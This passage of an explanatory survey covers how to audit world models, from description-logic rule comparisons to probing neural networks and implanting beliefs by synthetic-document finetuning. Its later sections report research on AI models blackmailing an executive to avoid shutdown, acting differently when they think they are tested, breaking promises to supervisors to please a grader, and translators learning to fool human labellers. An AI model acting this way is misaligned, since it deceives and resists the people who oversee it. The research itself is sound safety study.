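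Witnesses matter because people often change conclusions on purpose. *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) describes a developer who defines a web service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, then adds that it also takes a user ID, which is neither. The witness is a service of this type whose inputs are all integers or arrays. The old rules allow it, but the new ones do not. The developer may have intended this change, but should check any program that relied on the old rules.

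Additions that only introduce abstract terms can often pass a quicker test, which is to replace each new term with "everything" and check whether every added rule becomes trivially true. For example, "every allergy is a disposition" passes because it becomes "every allergy is something". Botoeva and colleagues explain that if rules pass this kind of test, one can safely add them to any rule set that doesn't use the new terms. Change A passes too, but change B also uses the term "beta-lactam", so the guarantee does not cover the two together. An addition that fails the test may still be harmless.

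### What the comparison costs

The difficulty of the full comparison depends on what the rules can express.

| Language | What it adds | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| EL, one non-circular rule or definition per term | "and", "some" | polynomial |
| EL, any rules | circular and compound rules | exponential |
| ALC | "not", "or", "only" | double exponential |
| ALCQI | counting, reversed relations | double exponential |
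| ALCQIO | categories for single named individuals | undecidable |

Double exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10. Ghilardi and colleagues found that for ALC, the time is double exponential only in the size of the addition and single exponential in the size of the existing rules. Checking a small addition to a large rule set therefore takes much less time than checking a merger of two large ones. But the smallest witness can be triple exponential in size, which is too long for anyone to read.

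Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007) proved in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* that the problem becomes undecidable in ALCQIO. This limit matters in practice because a rule about one particular hospital or reactor needs a category with a single member. The paper also shows that the stricter, model-based form of conservativeness is undecidable even in ALC. According to Botoeva and colleagues, it is undecidable in EL too.

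### Results on medical vocabularies

Many large medical vocabularies fit, or nearly fit, the row of the table that requires the least computation. In *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2014) built a program called CEX2 for a slightly extended version of EL and used it to compare the January and July 2009 versions of SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with over 300,000 terms. Their signatures were 159 subsets of terms that the UK used in specific areas of health care.

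In 41 of the 159 subsets, the July version had conclusions that the January version lacked. The size of a subset was a poor guide to how much had changed. A subset of 90,503 terms had new conclusions for about two dozen of them, while one of 75,879 terms had new conclusions for thousands. The published results do not cover conclusions that the July version lost. An auditor would need those too, because losing a conclusion can be dangerous, as change B showed.

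In a subset called Labinvest, 2,520 of 3,904 terms implied something new. A simpler comparison, which checked only which named terms fell under which others, would have found just 133 of these, because the rest involved compound descriptions. The full comparison took about six minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, or 12 seconds when another program first extracted the *module*, the part of each rule set that determines every conclusion about the chosen terms.

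Konev and colleagues also compared successive versions of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, after removing the 5–8% of rules that their program could not handle. Between two versions, 33,487 of about 38,000 shared terms gained new consequences. Such jumps came mostly from changes to a few very general terms. Another version added a similar number of rules without such a jump, so an auditor could not have judged from the number of edited rules how much the consequences had changed.

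### Rules and what people take them to mean

CEX2 compares what rules imply, but people also rely on names and comments. *What is an Ontology?* (Neuhaus, 2018) gives the example of a rule that nothing is both a dog and a German Shepherd, with a comment that the German Shepherd is a popular breed of dog. Software finds no contradiction because it does not interpret the comment.

The pharmacy has the same problem after changes A and B. The term "PenicillinAllergy" now covers allergies to cefalexin, which is not a penicillin. The assistant works as intended, but a nurse who reads the term on a screen may conclude that the patient cannot take amoxicillin.

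Checking the meanings of terms is hard in a large rule set. Neuhaus describes a manufacturer whose rules cover a phone's design, electronics, assembly and recycling. A different specialist writes each part, so no one person knows everything in the rules. Each specialist can check their own part, but somebody also has to check that they all use shared terms the same way.

### When missing facts count as false

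A rule-based system also needs a policy on missing information. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement is unknown if the facts and rules neither prove nor disprove it. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement is false if the facts and rules do not prove it. A system can also make a *local* closed-world assumption, which treats only some kinds of record as complete. Description logics normally use the open-world assumption, while many databases use the closed-world assumption.

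This setting adds no facts about any particular thing, but it can change what a system does. Suppose a record shows that a piece of software passed its tests, but has nothing about a manager's approval or open incidents. One company releases software if and only if it has passed its tests and has approval. Another releases it if and only if it has passed its tests and has no open incident.

| Records treated as complete | First company | Second company |
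|---|---|---|
| none | ask | ask |
| all | deny | approve |
| approvals only | deny | ask |
| incidents only | ask | approve |

The closed-world assumption is therefore not conservative. It also complicates the audit, because a new rule or fact can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, a newly recorded incident changes the second company's "approve" to "deny".

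*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models follow such a setting when the instructions state it. The test used 320 scenarios in eight areas, including hospital access and software deployment. Each scenario was presented under the open, closed and local assumptions with the same facts and rules, making 960 questions. The correct answer depended on the setting in 192 scenarios and stayed the same in the other 128. In a second version, the models had to approve, deny or request more information.

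| Model | All questions correct | Setting-dependent scenarios correct under all three settings | Asked when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% |

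A model can score well overall without following the setting. A baseline that always used the same assumption got 70% of all questions right but none of the setting-dependent scenarios. Most of the models had particular trouble with the local assumption. DeepSeek V4 Pro was always right when the relevant kind of record was incomplete, but when the instructions declared that kind of record complete, the model correctly answered "false" only 62% of the time.

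Asking too rarely is more worrying than asking too often, which wastes time but is usually safe. When Belardinelli and colleagues divided the evidence between a complete source and an incomplete one, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated facts missing from the incomplete source as false in about 30% of the relevant cases. At the second company, a system that did this with an incomplete incident log would release software that it should have asked about.

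These tests used short, formulaic scenarios, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the task is possible for a language model. Designers can also have ordinary software apply the setting instead of relying on a model.

### Proposals that rest safety on a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed basing the safety of powerful AI on an explicit world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

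Such a world model would usually need probabilities and physics, which standard description logics lack, so software like CEX2 could check only its categories and definitions. The same steps still show where an audit should concentrate. The signature should contain every term in the specification, as well as the terms for the AI's actions and sensor readings. Auditors need to check any rule that affects conclusions in those terms, and which records the system treats as complete. People also need to check that the terms match what they are supposed to describe.

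The designers can leave a question unsettled if its answer doesn't affect those conclusions. The pharmacy, for example, doesn't have to settle whether allergies are dispositions or processes. But if a specification forbids causing suffering to conscious beings, "conscious" belongs in the signature, and the designers can't set aside their disagreements about consciousness.

Modules could make this review manageable. For a subset of 1,221 terms from SNOMED CT, which has more than 300,000, Konev and colleagues obtained a module with about 7,100 terms. An auditor interested only in that subset could ignore everything outside the module.

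A serious objection is that no model covers everything that can happen. The pharmacy's rules do not mention counterfeit tablets or patients who share their medicine with a neighbor, so a proof based on those rules guarantees nothing about such events. Comparing two rule sets can miss these gaps too, because both may leave out the same thing. The open-world assumption helps only with gaps that the vocabulary can express. A system can treat "this patient has an allergy" as unknown, but if it has no term for counterfeits, it cannot represent the possibility that the tablets are counterfeit.

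AI-written rules could make larger world models practical, but they do not yet work as well as rules from experts. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on nine leading AI models on tasks in areas such as chemistry, clinical guidelines and computer policy. Agents that could already look up documents succeeded 6.1 percentage points more often when they also organized what they found into a rule set. They still did 13 points worse than with rules derived from experts' work. The rule sets were also small, with a median of three categories, and each served a single task that existing software could grade. A model of a whole hospital would be much harder to write, and no such software would exist to grade it.

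The best reply to the objection is to use these guarantees where people have already made the surroundings simple. Railway signalling and software deployment involve few kinds of event, and engineers can exclude many other kinds by design. Elsewhere, designers can add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simple, safe default when they disagree. This works only if the sensors detect the mismatch in time and the default is still safe when the model is wrong. In the pharmacy, the default might be to send every order to a pharmacist, but counterfeit tablets with the right label would not trigger it.

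## Auditing a world model learned by a neural network

A neural network that has learned about the world from data holds any assumptions in its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of rules. No program can compute everything that follows from these weights the way CEX2 can for a medical vocabulary. An auditor can only ask the network questions and compare the answers, or look inside it for signs of how it produced them.

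The test for concrete differences is therefore statistical. The auditor chooses a set of questions, which serves as the signature, and a *distribution* of situations, meaning which situations arise and how often. Two networks agree if they give nearly the same answers in nearly all of those situations. If they really differed in 0.3% of situations, the chance of finding no difference in 1,000 situations picked at random would be only about 5%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An auditor who finds no difference in 1,000 situations can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But this holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution, whereas a conservation theorem covers every statement in its class, including those that nobody has thought to check.

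### Three ways for two models to match

A world model does not need to capture every aspect of the environment, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, so the auditor has to decide which differences count. Three definitions are common:

- Two models are *observationally equivalent* if, for every plan of action, they give the same probability to every sequence of observations.
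- They are *bisimilar* if we can match up their states so that matched states look the same and, whatever the action, lead to each group of matched states with the same probability.
- They are *value equivalent*, for a given goal and set of plans, if they give each plan the same expected value.

Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket that half the time pays $10 and otherwise pays nothing. The holder can play it or sell it back for $4. Here are three models of the ticket:

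- *Printed*: the factory fixed the result in advance, as with a scratch card.
- *Drawn*: a computer draws the result at the moment the holder plays.
- *Flat*: every ticket pays $5.

Playing has an expected value of $5 in all three models, so they are value equivalent for a holder who wants as much money as possible, and the holder plays. The printed and drawn models are also observationally equivalent, because both predict $10 half the time and nothing the other half. They are not bisimilar, because in the printed model a ticket is already a winner or a loser before anyone plays it, and a winner is certain to pay $10. The drawn model has no state before play in which a ticket is certain to pay $10. If we give each ticket in the printed model a hidden serial number that affects nothing, the new model is bisimilar to the original.

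The differences begin to matter when the options or the goal change. Suppose a shop offers to scan the ticket for $1 before the holder decides. In the printed model, the scan reveals the result, so the holder can play winners for $10 and sell losers for $4. That averages $7, or $6 after the fee. In the other two models, the scan reveals nothing useful.

| Model | Play | Sell | Scan, then decide |
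|---|---|---|---|
| printed | $5 | $4 | $6 |
| drawn | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| flat | $5 | $4 | $4 |

A holder will now pay for the scan if they believe the printed model, but not if they believe the drawn model. The flat model goes wrong when the goal changes. If the holder needs $4 for the last bus home, the printed and drawn models both favor selling, which guarantees the fare. The flat model predicts that playing also guarantees it, with a dollar left over.

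Bisimilar models are observationally equivalent, and observationally equivalent models are value equivalent for goals about what one observes. The ticket example shows that neither implication holds in reverse. The printed result is like the heaters' hidden property, which affected no prediction until another assumption connected it to something measurable.

### What capable behavior reveals

An agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks reveals its world model through its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this under the following assumptions:

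1. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them do not change.
2. The agent sees the complete state and has at least two possible actions.
3. It does not choose at random, and it can pursue any goal that consists of up to n subgoals in order, or of a choice between such sequences.
4. For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

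Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that we can estimate p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent something like a bet. Suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 50 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open on more than k of them. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the likelier alternative. It presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. If it is a perfect planner, it switches at k = 15, and dividing 15 by 50 gives the door's 30% rate.

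This goal has 101 subgoals: the button, then a push and a result for each of 50 attempts. With δ = 0, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for n = 101 and 0.65 points for n = 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must have learned a good model if it can pursue long enough goals. So two such agents in the same environment must have similar models of what their actions do, even if they differ in other ways.

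They can still disagree about rare events. If p is 0.1% and n is 101, the permitted error is about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times p. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions while behaving as though the event never happened, and many of the events that safety auditors care about are rare. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only pursues goals about the next step, its behavior can't be used to infer anything useful about the probability of any transition.

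The method can work even when its strict assumptions don't hold. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover these agents. The model recovered from their choices was still fairly accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Because the method needs only an agent's choices, an auditor could in principle use it on a system whose weights are secret.

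The theorem shows that an agent's behavior contains a model of the environment, but not how the agent uses that information. It also doesn't identify which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. The probabilities it recovers are those of the real environment. To recover the agent's own beliefs, we would have to assume that the agent plans well according to them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, provided that δ is below ½. The goals must refer to the real state, even where the agent can't see it. If goals refer only to observations, an agent can be perfect at them without knowing how the hidden states work. So an agent that we judge only by its tickets' payouts never needs to learn whether the results are printed or drawn.

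### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

The theorem covers agents that succeed at many kinds of goals. A network that is excellent at one task may have a much worse model of the world than its results suggest.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that checking a network's moves one at a time is a weak test of its world model. Their example is a game in which players drop disks into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random will be right in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. They proposed testing longer continuations instead. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the positions differ, it should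 allow some continuation after one sequence but not the other.

They applied the test to networks trained on driving directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the turns predicted by a network trained on shortest routes were legal, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on whether it treated two routes to the same place alike. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from this second network's directions included streets with impossible orientations and roads that would have to pass over others. Random errors alone would not explain these flaws, because correct directions with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

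The problem showed up in the networks' behavior when they had to take detours. The researchers replaced some moves with randomly chosen legal ones and checked whether each network still completed a valid route.

| Share of moves replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves, so if each move had a 1% chance of being a detour, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that most of those trips failed. The second network handled detours better, probably because the random walks it was trained on passed through places that a sensible route would avoid.

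A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. Kepler had described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law.

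The researchers took software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers and ran it on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems. It found a different nonsensical formula for each sample. One was cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass, so distance had no effect on gravity. When the answers came instead from a simple program given the true positions, speeds and masses, the software found Newton's law every time.

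In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never fully learned this, and without accurate positions it couldn't compute distances or forces. Liu and colleagues supplied exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

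The network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal activity, and the network given only two encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. The first had in effect learned Kepler's model and the second Newton's, and the first made more accurate long-range forecasts. An auditor who chose between them by forecast accuracy would therefore have chosen the network that hadn't learned the law of gravity. This may not matter for a planet that keeps to its orbit. But a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves the ellipse that fits its past positions, so a model that only fits ellipses would have to fit a new one from scratch.

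This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newton's model if its design favors that model. It doesn't show that the original network learned it, and it used a simpler task with a single interval between observations.

### Same output, different insides

Changing the task exposed the faults in the Manhattan and orbit networks, but some networks can't be told apart by their outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

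The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The two pictures look identical. In the Picbreeder network, the same internal parts produce the left and right halves of the skull, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the second network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. They call the first kind of organization *unified* and *factored*, and the second *fractured* and *entangled*. They also changed many of the second network's weights together in random directions, in case this revealed an order that changing single weights had missed, but the network still looked disorganized.

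The difference would appear if someone tried to change the picture, for instance by training both networks to draw a face. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) follows up by examining how much networks forget when they learn something new. An auditor who approves a system that will keep learning should therefore not assume that two networks that give the same answers today will still do so after an update.

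It is unclear how far this applies to large models, but one reported error hints that it may. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten when the same sum used chickens, ducks and geese. Newer models rarely make such mistakes. As the skull example shows, though, we can't tell from correct answers alone whether the underlying organization has improved.

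### Translating concepts between models

If an overseer's model and a network's model make the same predictions, the overseer may still want to know whether the network has a given concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob implies that the network must have the concept if it is a *natural latent*, meaning it accounts for the whole link between two sets of observations and can be worked out from either set alone.

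A coin shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time, and we flip it twice. Alice explains the flips by which coin it is. Bob never thinks about types of coin. His model says that the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails and that the second matches it 82% of the time. The two models give every result the same probability:

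| Result | Alice's calculation | Bob's calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² | ½ × 0.82 | 41% |
| heads, then tails | ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 | ½ × 0.18 | 9% |
| tails, then heads | ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 | ½ × 0.18 | 9% |
| two tails | ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² | ½ × 0.82 | 41% |

Bob's model has nothing that corresponds to the type of coin. The best anyone could do is guess from his first flip, which would be wrong 10% of the time. But if we flip the coin 1,000 times, take a break, and flip it another 1,000 times, either batch reveals the type of coin almost with certainty. We can then work out the type of coin from whatever variables Bob uses to explain why the batches resemble each other.

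To illustrate the approximate version of the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias could be anything and ask whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Knowing the next 1,000 flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that any variable that fully explains the link between the two batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

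The scanner did the same for the lottery ticket. Previously, only the payout depended on the printed result. The scanner's reading also depends on it, so a model that predicts both the reading and the payout correctly has to represent the result.

These guarantees mean that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it. Researchers call this task *ontology identification*. It involves working out which part of a learned model, if any, corresponds to a term people care about. It is the reverse of an ontological crisis, in which an agent has to reinterpret its own goal.

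One could try to automate the search by training a second network, a translator, to read the first one's internal activity and answer people's questions. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center explained why this might go wrong. Suppose the first network guards a diamond in a vault, and people label examples "safe" or "stolen" by watching a camera. The translator can match their labels either by reporting what the first network's model represents or by predicting what a person watching the camera would think. These methods give different answers when a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. People wrongly label that example "safe", so training rewards the translator for predicting what they think.

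More computing power or a more capable AI doesn't remove this problem, because it only finds the highest-scoring translator faster. The trainers could stage some thefts and label them correctly, which would distinguish the two translators as long as real thieves use similar tricks. They could also look for signs of the diamond that don't depend on the camera, such as the weight on its stand. Natural latents suggest why this should help, since any accurate model has to contain a concept that shows up in several independent places. Automation can do much of the work of proposing translations, but people still need a way to tell right translations from wrong ones that works even if people are easy to fool.

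### Conducting the audit

An auditor should first choose questions based on the decisions the system will make, including decisions it may face later. Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello shows what a poor choice can miss. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to output the whole board. The resulting boards often had pieces of the wrong color but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. An auditor who asked only about legal moves would have missed these errors, but asking who was winning might have revealed them. No list of questions is complete, so the auditor should also ask people who know the subject what the list leaves out.

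The next step is to test the network outside its training situations. Random tests would probably miss rare events, such as the farming plan's tampering with the scale, so the auditor should stage them deliberately. The taxi study's harshest detours replaced moves with the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When 75% of moves were replaced this way, even the network trained on random walks completed only about half its routes. Such tests can still miss surprises that the auditor didn't think to stage.

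The auditor should also test changes together, for the same reason that the pharmacy's two rule changes had to be tested together. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 100 conditions have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A transfer test gives some of the same information with less work, because it checks whether the network applies one model everywhere or uses a separate trick for each task. The auditor trains copies of the network on a few examples of a new task and looks at how they generalize.

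The choice of new task matters here too. In one test, Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label and checked whether a network would give the same label to different games that reached the same board. A transformer that had learned Othello did no better at this than one that had learned nothing. But when the task was to say which color had more pieces, the first transformer was right 96% of the time and the second 75%. The first had clearly learned something useful about the board that the random-label test did not reveal. An auditor should therefore use tasks like those the system will meet. Outsiders often can't retrain a company's model, and putting examples in the prompt instead is a weaker substitute. The researchers did this with the force problem for three leading language models of 2025 and got mostly poor answers, but they tried only five solar systems.

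When auditors can't tell from a network's behavior what world model it has learned, they have to examine its internal activity. They usually do this with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from that activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it consistently. Probes could read the current intersection from the Manhattan networks with at least 91% accuracy, although the same networks treated two routes to that intersection as if they led to different places.

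The main lesson of the 2026 work on orbits is to probe for rival models and compare the results. Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network encoded the force with a fit of 0.999 out of 1, but it also encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with a fit of about 0.9. An auditor who probed only for the ellipse would have seen what looked like good evidence for Kepler's model. Comparing the two fits showed that Newton's was the better description. To test whether the network uses an encoded quantity, an auditor can then alter it and see whether the network's output changes as it should under that model.

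A probe can detect only the concepts an auditor thinks to test for. Liu and colleagues could search for force because Newton had already described it. If a network predicts something by a method nobody has thought of, every probe may fail, and the auditor will not know whether the network has no coherent model or has one that people lack the concepts to recognize.

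## Measuring whether changed beliefs change what language models do

Researchers who can retrain a language model can test how a belief affects its behavior without first finding where the network stores that belief. They train two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about one thing, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare what the copies do. In this kind of research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

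The tasks determine what the comparison can show. Suppose one copy believes that cakes normally bake at 450°F and the other that they bake at 350°F. Asking each copy for the right temperature shows only what it has learned to say. To see whether the belief affects the copy's work, a researcher can ask for a program that controls an oven. Asking for a program that sorts a list should show no difference between the copies. If there is one, the training changed something besides the belief.

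Several other things can create a difference between the copies or hide one:

- *Role-play.* The model may go along with a claim that it still treats as false, as it would in a story.
- *Wording.* Stating a belief in the prompt adds words, which can affect the answer whether or not the model believes them.
- *Belief transfer.* A model that learns one thing may infer others. If it learns that examiners like short answers, it may conclude that users do too.
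- *Imitation.* If the training text describes AI systems acting on the belief, the model can copy them without holding it.
- *Damage.* Extra training can make a model more gullible or worse at its work.

### How deep implanted beliefs go

In 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced *synthetic document finetuning*, a way of giving a model a false belief. Researchers describe a world in which a false claim is true and have a language model turn the description into thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the claim as fact. They then train the target model on these documents, much as it was first trained on ordinary text.

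Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. They compared it with stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. Direct editing rarely produced a coherent belief. Prompting and training on documents each changed how the model did practical tasks and how it estimated quantities several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

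When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the second model. Telling a trained model that someone had just taught it something false, or giving it more time to reason, made little difference. How firmly a model held a belief depended mostly on how plausible the belief was to begin with.

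| Kind of claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | held, and looked like real knowledge inside the model |
| plausible earlier event | a golfer turned down a rival league in 2022 | held, and sometimes looked like real knowledge |
| subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually held, but a specially trained probe could pick it out |
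| obvious falsehood | gravity weakens with the cube of distance | fragile |

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. One question is therefore not enough to tell whether a model holds a belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted only isolated facts, and they note that many uses in AI safety would require implanting values or whole systems of belief.

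A year later, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a separate training run for every belief. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

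Counting only answers that don't name the prompt is meant to exclude role-play. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger also checked the models' internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared much more often after false facts than after true ones, and in the trained model the difference nearly vanished. However, a larger model with 27 billion parameters acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without naming the prompt at most about 20% of the time, so most of what looked like belief in that model was compliance.

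They also measured damage from the training by asking models whether various things were real, including made-up minerals and rivers. The original model put the average probability that the made-up things were real at 0.8%. The average was 34% for models that had each learned one false fact from documents, and 12% for the model trained on many tagged facts. So teaching a model a single falsehood can also make it more likely to rate things that don't exist as real. An experimenter who compared such a model only with the original could mistake this broader change for an effect of the belief.

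### Beliefs that never reach the task

Some models can repeat a fact they have learned but don't use it when doing a task. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of the evaluation organization Apollo Research call this a "saliency problem". For example, a model might learn from general documents that European regulators prefer code that catches its own errors, but fail to recall this when a user asks it to reorganize a TypeScript program. Training on documents about what regulators want from TypeScript programs could make the model more likely to recall the fact.

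Such remedies have drawbacks. Højmark and Scheurer sometimes left out the ordinary web text that researchers usually mix with the synthetic documents, which made the new facts more salient. The trained models did worse on general benchmarks, and 2–10% of the answers from one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, degenerated into gibberish. Writing documents about the test situation also makes the test less informative, because the task becomes more like one that mentions the belief.

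Distance from the training text matters for opinions too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect as questions moved away from politics, but it still changed the models' behavior on a task that measures gender bias.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with two opposite beliefs. They wanted to know whether models do what their developers intend or whatever the models think will be rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores their output during training. The two usually coincide, so you can't tell from ordinary behavior which one a model is following.

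Their first design changed beliefs about one party at a time, but it failed because those beliefs transferred to other parties. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Models trained to please different parties shifted by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described.

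The revised design gives two parties conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks and the leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the reverse is true. Python programs work the same way with either, so a consistent shift toward the grader's choice can't be an attempt to write better code or to serve the leadership. The documents describe only what each party prefers and not how AI systems respond, so the copies have no described behavior to imitate. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favor the grader slightly.

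They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. One task required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the model could complete the task only by using it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

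| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. But this task comes close to mentioning that belief, because the documents described similar dilemmas. The results on coding style are better evidence that the belief affects unrelated work. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's taste over that of users or leaders. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

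The early version also shows why the experiment needs two trained copies. It broke the promise more often before training on the documents than either copy did afterward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent. An experimenter who trained only the first copy and compared it with the original would have concluded that believing the grader rewards finishing at any cost makes a model more honest.

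### Believing that a situation is a test

A model's belief that it is being tested could affect everything it does in a safety evaluation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in such scenarios (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Lynch and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

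These percentages don't show that the belief caused the behavior, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random. The model might hold back because it suspects a test. Or it might hold back for another reason, and in those runs also be more likely to comment on how contrived the situation is.

Sutradhar and Roger did assign the belief, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to accept facts in the tag. They told the model that the mailbox was a live corporate account and put this statement in different parts of the prompt.

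| Where the text appeared | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| in the tag | 8 of 120 |
| in the general instructions | 13 of 120 |
| in the user's message | 20 of 120 |

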